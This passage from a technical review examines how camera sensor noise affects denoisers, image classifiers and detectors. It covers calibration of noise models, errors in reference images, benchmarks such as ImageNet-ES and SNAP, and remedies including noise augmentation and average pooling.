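| Adding rounding | 39.27 | 36.30 |
| Real pairs of noisy and clean photographs | 38.60 | 36.29 |

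Training with the full noise model gained 5.3 decibels over training with Gaussian noise at factor 300, so the mean squared error was less than a third as large. It matched training on real pairs. Since Wei and colleagues calibrated every version on real cameras, the gain comes from the form of the noise rather than a better estimate of its strength.

Adding heavy tails to the noise model gave the largest gain at factor 300, 2.3 decibels. At factor 100 the gain was 0.8 decibels, less than that from replacing Gaussian with Poisson shot noise. Row noise and rounding added little in either case. The exact size of each gain depends on the order in which the components are added, but the sensor equations do predict that read noise matters more in dimmer light.

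These results do not carry over to every camera. On two Canon cameras, training with the simple Poisson-Gaussian model gave slightly better PSNR than training with the full model in three of four tests. On all four cameras Wei and colleagues tested, a network trained on real pairs from the Sony also did worse than one trained with the full model, probably because it had learned the noise of that one sensor.

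Exact calibration may matter less than these differences suggest. When Wei and colleagues left out the target camera's measurements and drew noise parameters from the other three cameras, the network did about as well as it had with those measurements. Training on a realistic range of noise seems to be enough, at least for denoising with cameras of this kind.

### When a phone's raw file is not raw

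Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, found that one noise model does not suit all recent sensors. They calibrated two Sony cameras and two cameras on an iPhone 11 Pro, and used the results to build SNIC, a collection of 6,602 images with calibrated artificial noise.

For the Sony cameras, the Poisson-Gaussian model was accurate, and adding recorded dark frames brought no measurable improvement. For the iPhone cameras, dark frames gave more realistic noise than the model's Gaussian read noise. The Sony result need not contradict the heavy tails that Wei and colleagues found in a Sony camera, because they tested pictures taken at 1/100 to 1/300 of the normal exposure, where read noise matters much more.

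Bhatt and Kaiser also concluded that the iPhones smooth uniform areas, such as a white card, even in raw files, and that no setting available to an app turns this off. The usual calibration cannot detect this smoothing. In the flat-field pictures, the variance of shot noise relative to white levelled off when it should have kept rising with the ISO setting. Textured scenes photographed with the same settings had much more noise.

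They corrected the model by measuring noise in textured scenes at two medium ISO settings and fitting

$$a=k\cdot \mathrm{ISO}^{m},$$

where $a$ is the shot-noise parameter and $k$ and $m$ are constants for each colour. The formula then supplied values for the other settings.

Many researchers skip calibration and use the noise parameters stored in raw files, which come from the manufacturer or, for the Sony cameras, from Adobe. On the iPhones, including the newer iPhone 15 Pro, these parameters levelled off in the same way. To measure the effect, Bhatt and Kaiser ran one pretrained denoiser on real noisy photographs and on artificial versions of the same scenes. If the artificial noise were perfect, both would get the same PSNR. The table shows how many decibels higher the artificial versions scored.

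| Camera | Stored parameters | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 5.33 | 1.89 |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 3.73 | 1.73 |
| Sony RX100 IV | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Sony A7R III | 1.36 | 1.31 |

All the artificial noise was easier to remove than the real noise. A denoiser evaluated only with the iPhone's stored parameters would therefore look several decibels better than it is. Calibration removed more than half of this overestimate for the iPhones and hardly changed the results for the Sony cameras.

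The test has two weaknesses. Bhatt and Kaiser evaluated the iPhone models on the same collection of scenes they had used to tune them, although they fitted only two numbers per colour. The artificial pictures also align perfectly with their references, while the real ones are separate exposures from theirs. A tiny shift between exposures lowers the score of the real pictures, so part of the remaining gap may come from misalignment rather than noise.

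### Errors in the reference images

All these scores depend on a supposedly noise-free reference image. No camera can record such an image, and each way of approximating it introduces errors.

Averaging many noisy frames does not remove the clipping bias described earlier, so nearly black areas of the reference are too bright. Averages can also have a colour error, like the one Mohammadi and colleagues found in SIDD's references.

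A single long exposure at low ISO avoids most of the clipping bias, but it is taken at a different moment from the noisy image. Plötz and Roth note that between the two exposures, objects can move, the camera can shift by a fraction of a pixel, the light can flicker or a cloud can pass. They also note that the exposure time and gain never exactly match the settings. They masked moving objects by hand and corrected the other errors with software.

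In a simulation with errors of realistic size, the uncorrected reference had a PSNR of 43.1 decibels relative to the true image. The best denoisers scored about 47 on the real raw images. With such a reference, a method that recovered the true image perfectly would have scored around 43, so the benchmark could not have ranked good methods reliably. Correction raised the reference's PSNR to 53.7 decibels, an error of about half a unit on a scale of 0 to 255. The correction still leaves small errors along strong edges and treats some of the noise as a change in lighting.

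Misalignment can also make uncorrelated noise look correlated. Images in the earlier RENOIR dataset were corrected only for overall brightness. When Plötz and Roth applied only this correction to their own images, the remaining errors were about five times as correlated between pixels as after full correction. Estimates of noise correlation made by subtracting a reference image, including those from SIDD, may be too high for the same reason.

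Finished JPEGs are harder still, because averaging cannot remove compression and processing artefacts that recur in every frame. Jaroensri and colleagues therefore averaged raw frames, then adjusted each reference to match the mean and spread of every colour channel in the denoised picture. The adjustment makes the comparison possible, but it keeps any overall error in brightness or colour from affecting the score.

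Adding artificial noise to a low-ISO photograph, as in SNIC, avoids misalignment, but the result is only as realistic as the noise model. Collections of real noise are small and ageing. SIDD has 30,000 images but only 10 scenes, and Bhatt and Kaiser point out that most such collections date from 2018 or earlier and include images from cameras as old as the iPhone 7.

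## How models perform on images captured with real noise

Denoising datasets such as SIDD and the Darmstadt dataset contain real noise but no object labels, so they cannot be used to measure how often a classifier or detector errs. Measuring this requires photographs of labelled scenes taken under many camera settings. These photographs take a long time to produce, and changing a setting usually changes a picture's brightness as well as its noise. In the existing tests, wrong brightness accounts for most of the loss in accuracy. Noise alone reduces accuracy only slightly in well-exposed pictures but much more in dark ones.

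### Photographs of a screen

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a television in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them with a Canon EOS RP, varying the ISO setting, shutter speed and aperture and switching two ceiling lamps on and off. The test portion uses 1,000 of the pictures and all 27 manual combinations of ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000, exposures of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second, and apertures of f/5, f/9 and f/16 (light falls with the square of the f-number). They also photographed every picture on auto exposure.

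The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the 11 models tested. OpenCLIP-h was trained on about two billion captioned images, and DINOv2-g on 142 million selected images.

| Model | Original pictures | Auto exposure | All 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
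| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The last column is slightly flattering, because Baek and colleagues picked the best setting on the same test pictures.

The averages cover a very wide range of accuracies. ResNet-50 scored 80.1% at ISO 250, 1/4 second and f/16 with the lamps off. It scored 0.6% at ISO 16,000, 1/4 second and f/5 with the lamps on, because that setting makes the picture about 650 times as bright and turns it white. The darkest setting gave about 1%. Neither failure is mainly due to noise, so the average over all settings depends heavily on how many extreme exposures the designers included.

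ResNet-50 did worse with auto exposure than it did on average across the manual settings, even though some of those settings produced nearly black or nearly white pictures. Baek and colleagues conclude that cameras choose exposures to suit human viewers rather than models. A simpler explanation is that the camera measured the whole frame, much of which was probably black, and so overexposed the picture on the screen. This would also explain why all 11 models did better with auto exposure when the lamps were on and the surroundings were less dark. ResNet-50's auto-exposure score is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform with auto exposure in an ordinary room.

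### A tenth of the light at nearly the same brightness

Baek and colleagues also publish the accuracy for each setting, and some pairs of settings come close to isolating noise. At the same shutter speed, going from f/5 to f/16 cuts the light to about a tenth. Raising the ISO setting eightfold makes up for most of that and leaves the picture about a fifth darker. The two photographs look much alike, but the second comes from about a tenth as many electrons, so with shot noise alone its SNR is about a third as high.

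The table shows three such pairs with the lamps off. Each arrow goes from accuracy at f/5 to accuracy at f/16, in percent.

| Brightness at f/5 | Shutter and ISO | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | OpenCLIP-h | DINOv2-g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/60 s, 250 → 2,000 | 78.7 → 78.5 | 83.0 → 82.8 | 93.8 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 93.8 |
| Half of that | 1/1000 s, 2,000 → 16,000 | 76.7 → 68.8 | 81.7 → 72.9 | 93.3 → 90.9 | 93.3 → 90.9 |
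| One seventeenth | 1/1000 s, 250 → 2,000 | 50.5 → 21.8 | 59.6 → 24.6 | 90.2 → 76.3 | 90.5 → 78.9 |

In the well-exposed pair, the extra noise made no measurable difference to accuracy, but with only 1,000 pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points.

ResNet-50 lost 8 points of accuracy in the middle pair. The slight darkening cannot explain this loss, because the network scored 76.7% at ISO 250 on pictures darker than either set in that pair. It lost 29 points in the darkest pair. Judging by how fast its accuracy falls with brightness at ISO 250, darkening accounts for about 8 of those 29 points and noise for most of the rest.

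The f/16 photographs in the last two rows of the same table have the same shutter speed and aperture, so the sensor collected the same number of electrons for each and only the ISO differed. ResNet-50 scored 21.8% at ISO 2,000 and 68.8% at ISO 16,000, so amplifying the same weak signal raised its score by 47 points. A network can apparently tolerate a lot of noise as long as the picture is roughly as bright as its training images.

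Performance dropped much less for the large models than for the small ones. The large models were also trained on far more images, so these results do not show whether size or training data explains the smaller drop.

The pairs are not perfect. Aperture affects sharpness, although a flat screen has no depth to fall out of focus. The lost light matters less to these networks than to one working at full resolution, because shrinking the 26-megapixel pictures averaged away much of the noise. A screen also emits its own light, so the lamps had little effect on most settings. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen cannot reproduce how light falls on solid objects.

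### Real objects at equal exposure

For SNAP, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed 100 scenes, each with two to five objects of one class, such as cups, backpacks or phones, on a grey table. They lit the scenes at 1,000 lux, like an overcast day, or at 10 lux, like twilight. A computer stepped a Canon EOS Rebel T7 through seven ISO settings, 18 shutter speeds and five apertures. After they discarded pictures that were almost entirely black or white, 37,558 remained.

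They wanted an even spread of camera settings because training sets lack one. They examined 13 datasets totalling 1.3 billion images, of which about 45 million still had their ISO, shutter speed and aperture recorded. In those images, the settings cluster at ISO 100, 200 and 400 and at a few shutter speeds, and most exposures are typical of daylight and well-lit rooms. Noisy high-ISO images are therefore probably rare in training sets. This evidence is limited, because only 3.8% of ImageNet's images and 1–6% of those in datasets gathered from the open web have these records.

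SNAP's most useful feature for studying noise is that many combinations of settings give the same brightness. For an f-number $N$ and an exposure time of $t$ seconds, the exposure value is

$$\mathrm{EV}=\log_2\frac{N^2}{t}-\log_2\frac{\mathrm{ISO}}{100}.$$

In the same light, settings with the same EV give equally bright pictures. For example, f/5.6 at 1/60 second and ISO 100 has an EV of about 11, and so does f/5.6 at 1/4000 second and ISO 6,400. The second picture received about one sixty-fourth of the light, so with shot noise alone its SNR is about an eighth as high. The objects, viewpoint and brightness are the same, so if a model recognizes the cups in only one of the pictures, noise is the most likely cause. Ordinary exposure tests cannot separate the effect of noise from that of brightness, because they change both together.

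Kotseruba and Tsotsos group the photographs of each scene by how many stops they lie from the best exposure. Within a group, several things still vary besides noise:

- A wide aperture blurs objects in front of or behind the plane of focus, and a very small one softens the whole picture through diffraction.
- Nothing in the scenes moves, so long exposures cause no motion blur, but an exposure of 30 seconds collects dark current.
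- The camera saved JPEGs, and cameras usually denoise more heavily at high ISO.
- A group mixes pictures taken at 10 and 1,000 lux, each with its own white balance.

Image brightness is not quite equal across the two light levels either. A hundredfold difference in light is 6.6 stops, but the reference exposures are EV 11 and EV 5, only 6 stops apart. If the lux values are exact, the pictures taken in dim light are about a third darker than their counterparts taken in bright light.

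Even by the lenient measure described earlier, the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the groups, and some others on more than 20%. Sensitivity remained high for well-exposed pictures. Everything that varies within a group contributes to these results, so they show that ordinary changes in camera settings can change a label, but not how often noise is the cause. Comparing the low-ISO and high-ISO pictures within each group, at one aperture and one light level, would isolate the effect of noise much better.

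Average accuracy is even less informative about noise. Only two of the 23 classifiers did about as well on SNAP as on ImageNet, and the others lost 10–50%. Part of the loss comes from changes in the design of objects rather than from the camera. Most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009, when phones had keys or hinges, and many networks misclassified SNAP's modern phones as iPods. On pictures within two stops of the best exposure, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy.

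All of the models got worse outside that range, and more so on dark pictures than on bright ones. The largest models degraded least. A ConvNeXt network trained on two billion captioned pictures still scored above 70% on pictures underexposed by five stops, which were nearly all black.

### Detectors, language models and people

The 16 object detectors in SNAP were more sensitive to exposure than the classifiers, and bright images lowered their performance more than dark ones. Within the equal-exposure groups, the detectors located objects fairly consistently, and most of the fluctuation came from objects they missed or misclassified. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that the cause lies in the detectors' backbone networks, most of which began as ImageNet classifiers and share the same errors.

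They also asked 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to name and count the objects. For comparison, 43 volunteers answered the same questions about 8,600 of the photographs. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a mask, which leaves the brain little time to process it further.

On well-exposed pictures, the volunteers scored 89%, while the three best models scored 80%, 78% and 77%. Over all exposures, however, the volunteers scored 66% and the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 77%. Pictures more than three stops underexposed looked black to the volunteers, who could only guess. A model receives the pixel values directly and can use differences that a person cannot see on a monitor.

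The nine-point human lead is a weak measure of the difference in vision between people and models. Four of the models beat the volunteers' best score of 98.3% at picking the right object class from a list, so the lead must have come from counting and from naming objects without a list. Correct answers also counted as wrong if they weren't in the requested format, which happened often with several models. But the short viewing time probably lowered the human scores. All the models were small open models from 2024, so the gap may no longer exist.

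The models were also sensitive to camera settings, but how sensitive each one was depended on the type of question. DeepSeek-VL-7B was very steady when it chose a class from a list, but fluctuated in 10–20% of the groups on the other questions. Qwen2-VL-7B was the steadiest model at naming objects freely, but fluctuated in 15–20% of the groups on the other questions. Since the picture is the same for each question, part of the instability must come from how the model turns visual information into an answer.

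### Finding people with few electrons

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) test a detector that works directly on raw images and report how many electrons the pixels collected, a figure missing from ImageNet-ES and SNAP. Their test set, AODRaw, contains photographs taken with a Sony A7 III in daylight, darkness, rain and fog. For each person in the photographs, they computed the mean number of electrons per pixel inside the box around that person. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), here the average precision averaged over ten thresholds for box overlap, from 50% to 95%.

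On the real photographs, the detector's accuracy seemed not to depend on brightness. Pais and colleagues sorted the people in the photographs into ten brightness bands, and the mAP stayed between 28% and 35%. It was 32% in the darkest band (3 to 34 electrons) and 28% in the brightest (more than 5,000).

They blame the flat result on a shortage of dark examples and state that fewer than 100 people averaged below 100 electrons. This does not fit their table, in which three bands below 96 electrons each contain about 500 correct detections. The shortage must be worst at the lowest light levels, where a single band covers 3 to 34 electrons. Differences in how large people appear could also hide an effect of light. The mAP was 11% for the smallest tenth or so of people and above 50% for the largest, and nothing ensures that people appear equally large in dark and bright photographs.

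Pais and colleagues therefore artificially darkened raw images of 500 brightly lit people, so that every light level showed the same people at the same size. They converted the pixel values to electrons, reduced the number of electrons, added noise to match what the sensor would produce at that level, and converted the result back to digital values. They did this once with the gain unchanged, as if the photographer had kept the same ISO setting, and once with a gain that restored the original brightness. The table gives the mAP in percent.

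| Mean electrons per pixel | Gain unchanged | Gain adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 29 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 33 | 18 | 27 |
| 14 | 10 | 26 |
| 11 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | – | 19 |

With the gain unchanged, the mAP fell from about 30% at 1,000 electrons to below 10% at 10, and the detector detected no people below 3.5 electrons. With the gain adjusted, it kept most of its performance even at 2 electrons, where shot noise alone limits the SNR of a pixel to 1.4. At 11 electrons it lost about 24 points with the original gain and 6 with the adjusted one, so roughly three quarters of the loss came from the darkness of the image rather than its noise.

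This agrees with the ImageNet-ES result, where a higher ISO setting recovered 47 points in the same light. It may also explain the flat result on the real photographs, since photographers and automatic cameras raise the ISO setting in the dark. Pais and colleagues point out that a detector should not depend so much on gain, which is only a multiplication. Software could apply that multiplication before detection.

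They then compared artificially darkened photographs with real dark ones. They paired brightly lit people with people of similar size in dark photographs and darkened each bright photograph to match its partner, adjusting the gain as well. Over three runs with 500 pairs each, the mAP was 31% on the artificially darkened photographs and 30% on the real ones. It was 33% when they only scaled the electron values down, which keeps the better SNR of the bright photograph. Realistic noise thus lowered the detector's mAP by about 2 points at these light levels, whereas leaving out the gain adjustment lowered it by 7.

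Scores on the artificial and real pictures were also close at most individual overlap thresholds, but at 80% the detector scored 18% on the artificial pictures and 15% on the real ones. This may mean that the detector is sensitive to differences between the two kinds of picture, or that people draw less accurate boxes around figures they can barely see. Similar averages from three runs do not prove that the two kinds are equivalent, and differences of a few points could go unnoticed.

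Four of the six authors work for Dotphoton, a Swiss imaging company that also paid part of the first author's doctoral scholarship. The experiment favours synthetic raw data, so it would be valuable for a group without such ties to repeat it with another camera and another detector.

### Whether synthetic scores predict real ones

The match that Pais and colleagues found applies to noise computed from a sensor model on raw images. Most researchers use ImageNet-C or related benchmarks, so they need to know whether a model that does well on those corruptions also does well on real photographs.

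Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on synthetic corruptions and natural pictures. A better classifier usually does better on every test, so they asked whether each model did better than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts. An advantage of this kind on synthetic corruptions transferred little to natural pictures, and often not at all.

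Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied in effect that the choice of corruptions matters. They grouped corruptions that test similar abilities and built a benchmark that balances the groups. Its scores tracked results on natural images better. By this reasoning, ImageNet-C counts noise three times, because a network that tolerates its Gaussian noise usually tolerates its shot and impulse noise too.

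The most favourable evidence comes from networks that label every pixel of a street scene. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in ordinary weather, on two sets of images. The first was Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity 3. The second was ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. Across the networks, average scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

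The correlations for single conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The study covers about 26 combinations of network parts, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.270 from zero. That comparison is also unpromising because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

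Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. This need not contradict Taori and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate the scores themselves, without removing what ordinary accuracy explains. Let $a$ be a network's score on clean pictures, $s$ its score on synthetic corruptions and $r$ its score in real bad weather. If $s$ and $r$ each depend linearly on $a$ and have nothing else in common, their correlation is

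$$\rho_{sr}=\rho_{sa}\,\rho_{ra}.$$

If performance on synthetic noise and performance on real noise each had a correlation of 0.87 with clean performance, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.76 between them. Such values are quite possible because the networks range from the old U-Net to much newer and stronger ones. In that case, the synthetic test would help to pick the better network, but the clean score would too.

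None of this evidence is specific to sensor noise. The natural pictures that Taori and colleagues used differ from ImageNet mainly in what they show. They include household objects in unusual positions, newly collected photographs and video frames. Some are surely noisy, but nobody sorted them by noise. Laugros and colleagues aim their benchmark at similar natural test sets. ACDC's night photographs must contain sensor noise, mixed with darkness, glare and artificial light, but Agnihotri and colleagues compare them with the brightness corruption, not with any of the three noise corruptions.

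In a small test, Baek and colleagues briefly retrained a ResNet-50 with different alterations of the training pictures and measured its accuracy on the synthetic images of ImageNet-C and the photographs of ImageNet-ES. Adding two strong methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, to simple colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%.

The experiment used only 1,000 original pictures for retraining, which is very little for methods that depend on variety. A ResNet-50 released with both methods built into its full training scored 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary version, but Baek and colleagues list it as trained on a larger set of pictures, which may account for the gain. Exposure dominates the ImageNet-ES average, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about noise. A proper test would compare many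 models' scores on synthetic noise with the accuracy they lose between low-ISO and high-ISO photographs of equal brightness, after allowing for their accuracy on clean images.

### Detectors that search by text

Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, extend the question to open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a text prompt names. Their main experiments use pixelation, simulated air turbulence and motion blur, none of which is noise in the sense used here, although the paper's title refers to noise. They chose turbulence and blur because these shift the detectors' internal features in ways similar to the shifts they saw with real driving photographs. Those photographs have no clean versions of the same scenes, so nobody can measure how much the bad conditions reduced accuracy in each one.

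Robustness here is the share of its clean performance that a detector keeps. On pixelated images from COCO, a standard detection benchmark, versions of YOLO-World kept 14–27%, while the largest versions of GLEE kept 84–88%. Robustness depended mostly on the backbone, the network that first processes the image. Three detectors with the same backbone, Swin-L, differed by at most 15 percentage points in any of the COCO tests, although their other parts and their training differed. This fits Kotseruba and Tsotsos's suspicion that detectors inherit their weaknesses from the classifiers inside them, and Pathak and colleagues report a similar pattern for simulated high-ISO noise. The amount of training data was only weakly related to robustness.

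The detectors coped better with pixelation when objects were large and when a picture contained only one or two of them. On ODinW-13, a group of test sets with many large, isolated objects, they kept about 60% of their performance under strong pixelation, nearly twice as much as on COCO. Sensor noise probably acts similarly, because a large object gives a detector more pixels to average over. If so, results on SNAP overstate how well detectors would handle noise in harder scenes, such as a distant pedestrian on a dark street, because SNAP's objects are large and stand on a plain grey cloth.

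## What reduces the damage: training, denoising and camera control

Developers can make a vision system less sensitive to noise by training the network on noisy pictures, changing its architecture, removing noise before recognition, or controlling the camera. Only camera control can collect more light, while the other methods can at best make better use of what the sensor has recorded.

### Training with added noise

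The most common method adds random noise to the training pictures and keeps their labels. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, a network $f$ and a loss $L$, training minimizes the average of

$$L\big(f(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The program draws a new $\delta$ each time it uses a picture, so the network cannot memorize the noise and has to rely on features that survive it. Training against random bit flips in low-voltage memory works on the same principle.

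In an early study, *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016), Rodner, Simon and colleagues tested networks that distinguish 200 species of birds. Turning just 4% of the pixels black lowered accuracy by about 20% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and by about 10% for VGG19. They then trained AlexNet while setting a tenth of its input values to zero at random. This greatly improved its accuracy on noisy pictures but reduced it on clean ones. They concluded that such training is worthwhile only if the test pictures are much noisier than the training pictures.

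Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that this tradeoff nearly disappears at the right noise strength. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with noise added to half the images in each batch. The best single strength was about $\sigma=0.5$, or 128 on a 0 to 255 scale, which is stronger than the noise at ImageNet-C's highest severity.

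The table shows accuracy in percent. The figures for ImageNet-C's three noise types follow from the published averages with and without them.

| Training | Clean pictures | Three noise types | Other 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 27 | 42.3 |
| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 54 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 75.9 | 59 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 76.1 | 65 | 45.2 |
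| Worst-case independent noise | 76.0 | 65 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 40 | 50.4 |

Training on speckle noise, which grows in proportion to a pixel's brightness, doubled accuracy on the three noise types in the benchmark's main set, even though speckle is not one of them. Training on Gaussian noise also helped with blur, weather and compression, but AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each picture, helped more.

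Half of each training batch was clean, which may explain why the network lost little accuracy on clean pictures. Rusak and colleagues also used a newer network and far more training data than the bird study, and either difference could explain the result. No experiment separates these explanations.

### Overfitting to one kind of noise

A network can learn to handle one noise distribution without becoming robust to others. For example, a network trained on independent Gaussian noise can learn to average neighbouring pixels, which works poorly if neighbours share the same error. The network that scored 57% on fresh Gaussian noise but 10% on the JPEG-compressed version probably had this problem.

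Rusak and colleagues found that the effect of training with noise depends on the noise's strength. Weak noise leaves the images too similar to clean ones, while very strong noise makes the network specialize in that noise. They suggest that an earlier team found no benefit for unseen corruptions because it used much stronger noise.

To measure the overfitting, they built a small second network that turns Gaussian random numbers into the noise distribution that harms the classifier most. This generator treats each pixel separately, so it cannot coordinate changes across the picture as an adversarial perturbation does. The ordinary ResNet-50 typically tolerated about 26 units of Gaussian noise per colour value, but only 10 units of this worst-case noise. Training with Gaussian noise of five strengths raised the tolerance to about 86 units for Gaussian noise, but only to 16 for the worst-case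 noise.

Training the classifier and the generator against each other raised the tolerance for worst-case noise to about 63 units. Half of each batch stayed clean, 30% received the generator's current noise, and 20% received noise from its earlier versions. Without the noise from earlier versions, the classifier lost some of its robustness to old noise, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% instead of 51.1%.

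Ordinary adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, with severe losses on fog and low contrast. Ford and colleagues, however, saw an overall gain on the small CIFAR-10 images. The hybrid adversarial training described earlier differs because it trains denoisers.

Rusak and colleagues recommend training with one noise strength rather than several because it works better on corruptions other than noise. On the three noise types, the network trained with five strengths did better, at 65% compared with 59%, though it had an advantage because the benchmark uses exactly those five strengths. A developer who cares mainly about sensor noise should still probably vary the strength, since the amount of noise in a camera's pictures varies with the light.

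### Learning capture effects from photographs

Rusak and colleagues tested their method only on artificial corruptions. Datasets such as ImageNet-ES have since let researchers train and test on real photographs, but taking enough of them is slow. *ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026) used a limited number of photographs to train networks to imitate the effects of camera settings and lighting.

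The method uses CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate pictures between two styles. One makes an ordinary picture look as if the camera had taken it under a given condition, and the other reverses the change. Training penalizes the networks if a picture differs much from the original after both translations, which makes the networks less likely to change what it shows.

Each of 128 combinations of lighting, ISO, shutter speed and aperture has its own translator, trained on 200 ordinary pictures and 200 photographs. Applying all the translators to 800 new pictures produced 102,400 synthetic images.

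To test these images, they briefly retrained a ResNet-50 on 800 pictures, after replacing half of them with real or synthetic captures. The table shows its percentage accuracy on real ImageNet-ES photographs taken with settings not used in training.

| Other changes to the training pictures | No captures | Real captures | Synthetic captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 49.6 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
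| Also colour changes | 50.0 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | 49.6 | 54.6 | 53.7 |

Synthetic captures raised accuracy by 4.1 to 5.1 points over the first entry, and real ones raised it by 4.3 to 5.8, so synthetic images are nearly as useful as real ones for this test. DeepAugment and AugMix alone did not help.

Taking 200 images for each of 128 conditions still requires 25,600 photographs, so the saving is smaller than it first appears. The classifier's own training set has only 400 captures, so an obvious comparison would be to train the classifier directly on the 25,600 photographs. The test photographs also come from the same camera and screen as the training photographs, so it is unclear how well the translators imitate another camera.

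Kim and colleagues also claim a benefit for ImageNet-C, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all of the reported 7-point gain came from DeepAugment and AugMix. The synthetic captures left accuracy unchanged at 51.0% when added to cropping and flipping alone, and raised it by about 0.2 points when added to the other alterations.

On ImageNet-ES Diverse, a harder test set described below, retraining with synthetic captures raised accuracy from 12.3% to 15.7–16.7%, and retraining with real captures raised it to 16.9–17.9%. Retraining cannot recover much from pictures that are almost entirely black or white.

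The paper also compares the images by the responses they produce in early layers of VGG19. It uses UMAP to plot these responses on a map where similar images lie close together. Real and synthetic captures overlapped, while ImageNet-C's corruptions formed separate clusters. The paper reports in its text that the synthetic captures were up to 18 times closer to the real ones than ImageNet-C was, but the distances printed with the maps give a factor of only four to six.

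This comparison uses only four pictures from a single class. UMAP is designed mainly to keep neighbours together, so distances between clusters on its maps are unreliable. ImageNet-C also contains fog, blur and snow, which should look different from changes in exposure. The maps are therefore weak evidence about whether the synthetic noise resembles sensor noise.

Another reason to doubt the noise is that a standard CycleGAN always gives the same output for the same picture, so its grain is a fixed texture rather than a fresh random sample. The gain on ImageNet-ES may come mostly from learning to handle wrong exposure, which dominates that test.

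### Pooling, patches and input scaling

Some networks pass on less noise because of how they combine neighbouring values. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise, and trained smaller sets of networks to isolate the effects of single design choices.

Their clearest result concerns pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with one. Let the clean values be $S_1,\dots,S_k$, each with independent Gaussian noise $\eta_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$. By the averaging rule given earlier, the error of average pooling has a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. Max pooling keeps the largest noisy value. If $S_j$ is the largest clean value, then

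$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i(S_i+\eta_i)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[S_j+\eta_j]=S_j,$$

because the maximum is never below the $j$-th value. Max pooling therefore tends to make the output too large.

In a uniform area, max pooling over groups of four gives an output that is about $1.03\sigma$ too high on average. Its mean squared error is $1.55\sigma^2$, about six times the $0.25\sigma^2$ of average pooling. If one value is far above the others, max pooling passes on that value and its noise, so its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$.

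The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 variant trained with each kind of pooling near its input, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Clean, max | Clean, average | Noisy, max | Noisy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 | 53.6 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 80.5 | 81.6 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| Aircraft | 68.8 | 69.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| Birds | 67.3 | 65.9 | 26.0 | 31.1 |
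| Cars | 84.8 | 83.2 | 54.8 | 55.3 |

Average pooling did better on all five noisy test sets, by between half a point and 13 points, but it did up to 1.6 points worse on clean pictures. The theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size, because it measures how far noise moves each output but not how much useful detail the output keeps.

The theory also assumes that errors are independent. In a ResNet, pooling follows a convolution whose windows overlap, so neighbouring values share some noise even if the pixel noise is independent. Camera processing adds more correlation, so averaging should help less with processed photographs than the formula predicts. These experiments used only artificial Gaussian noise.

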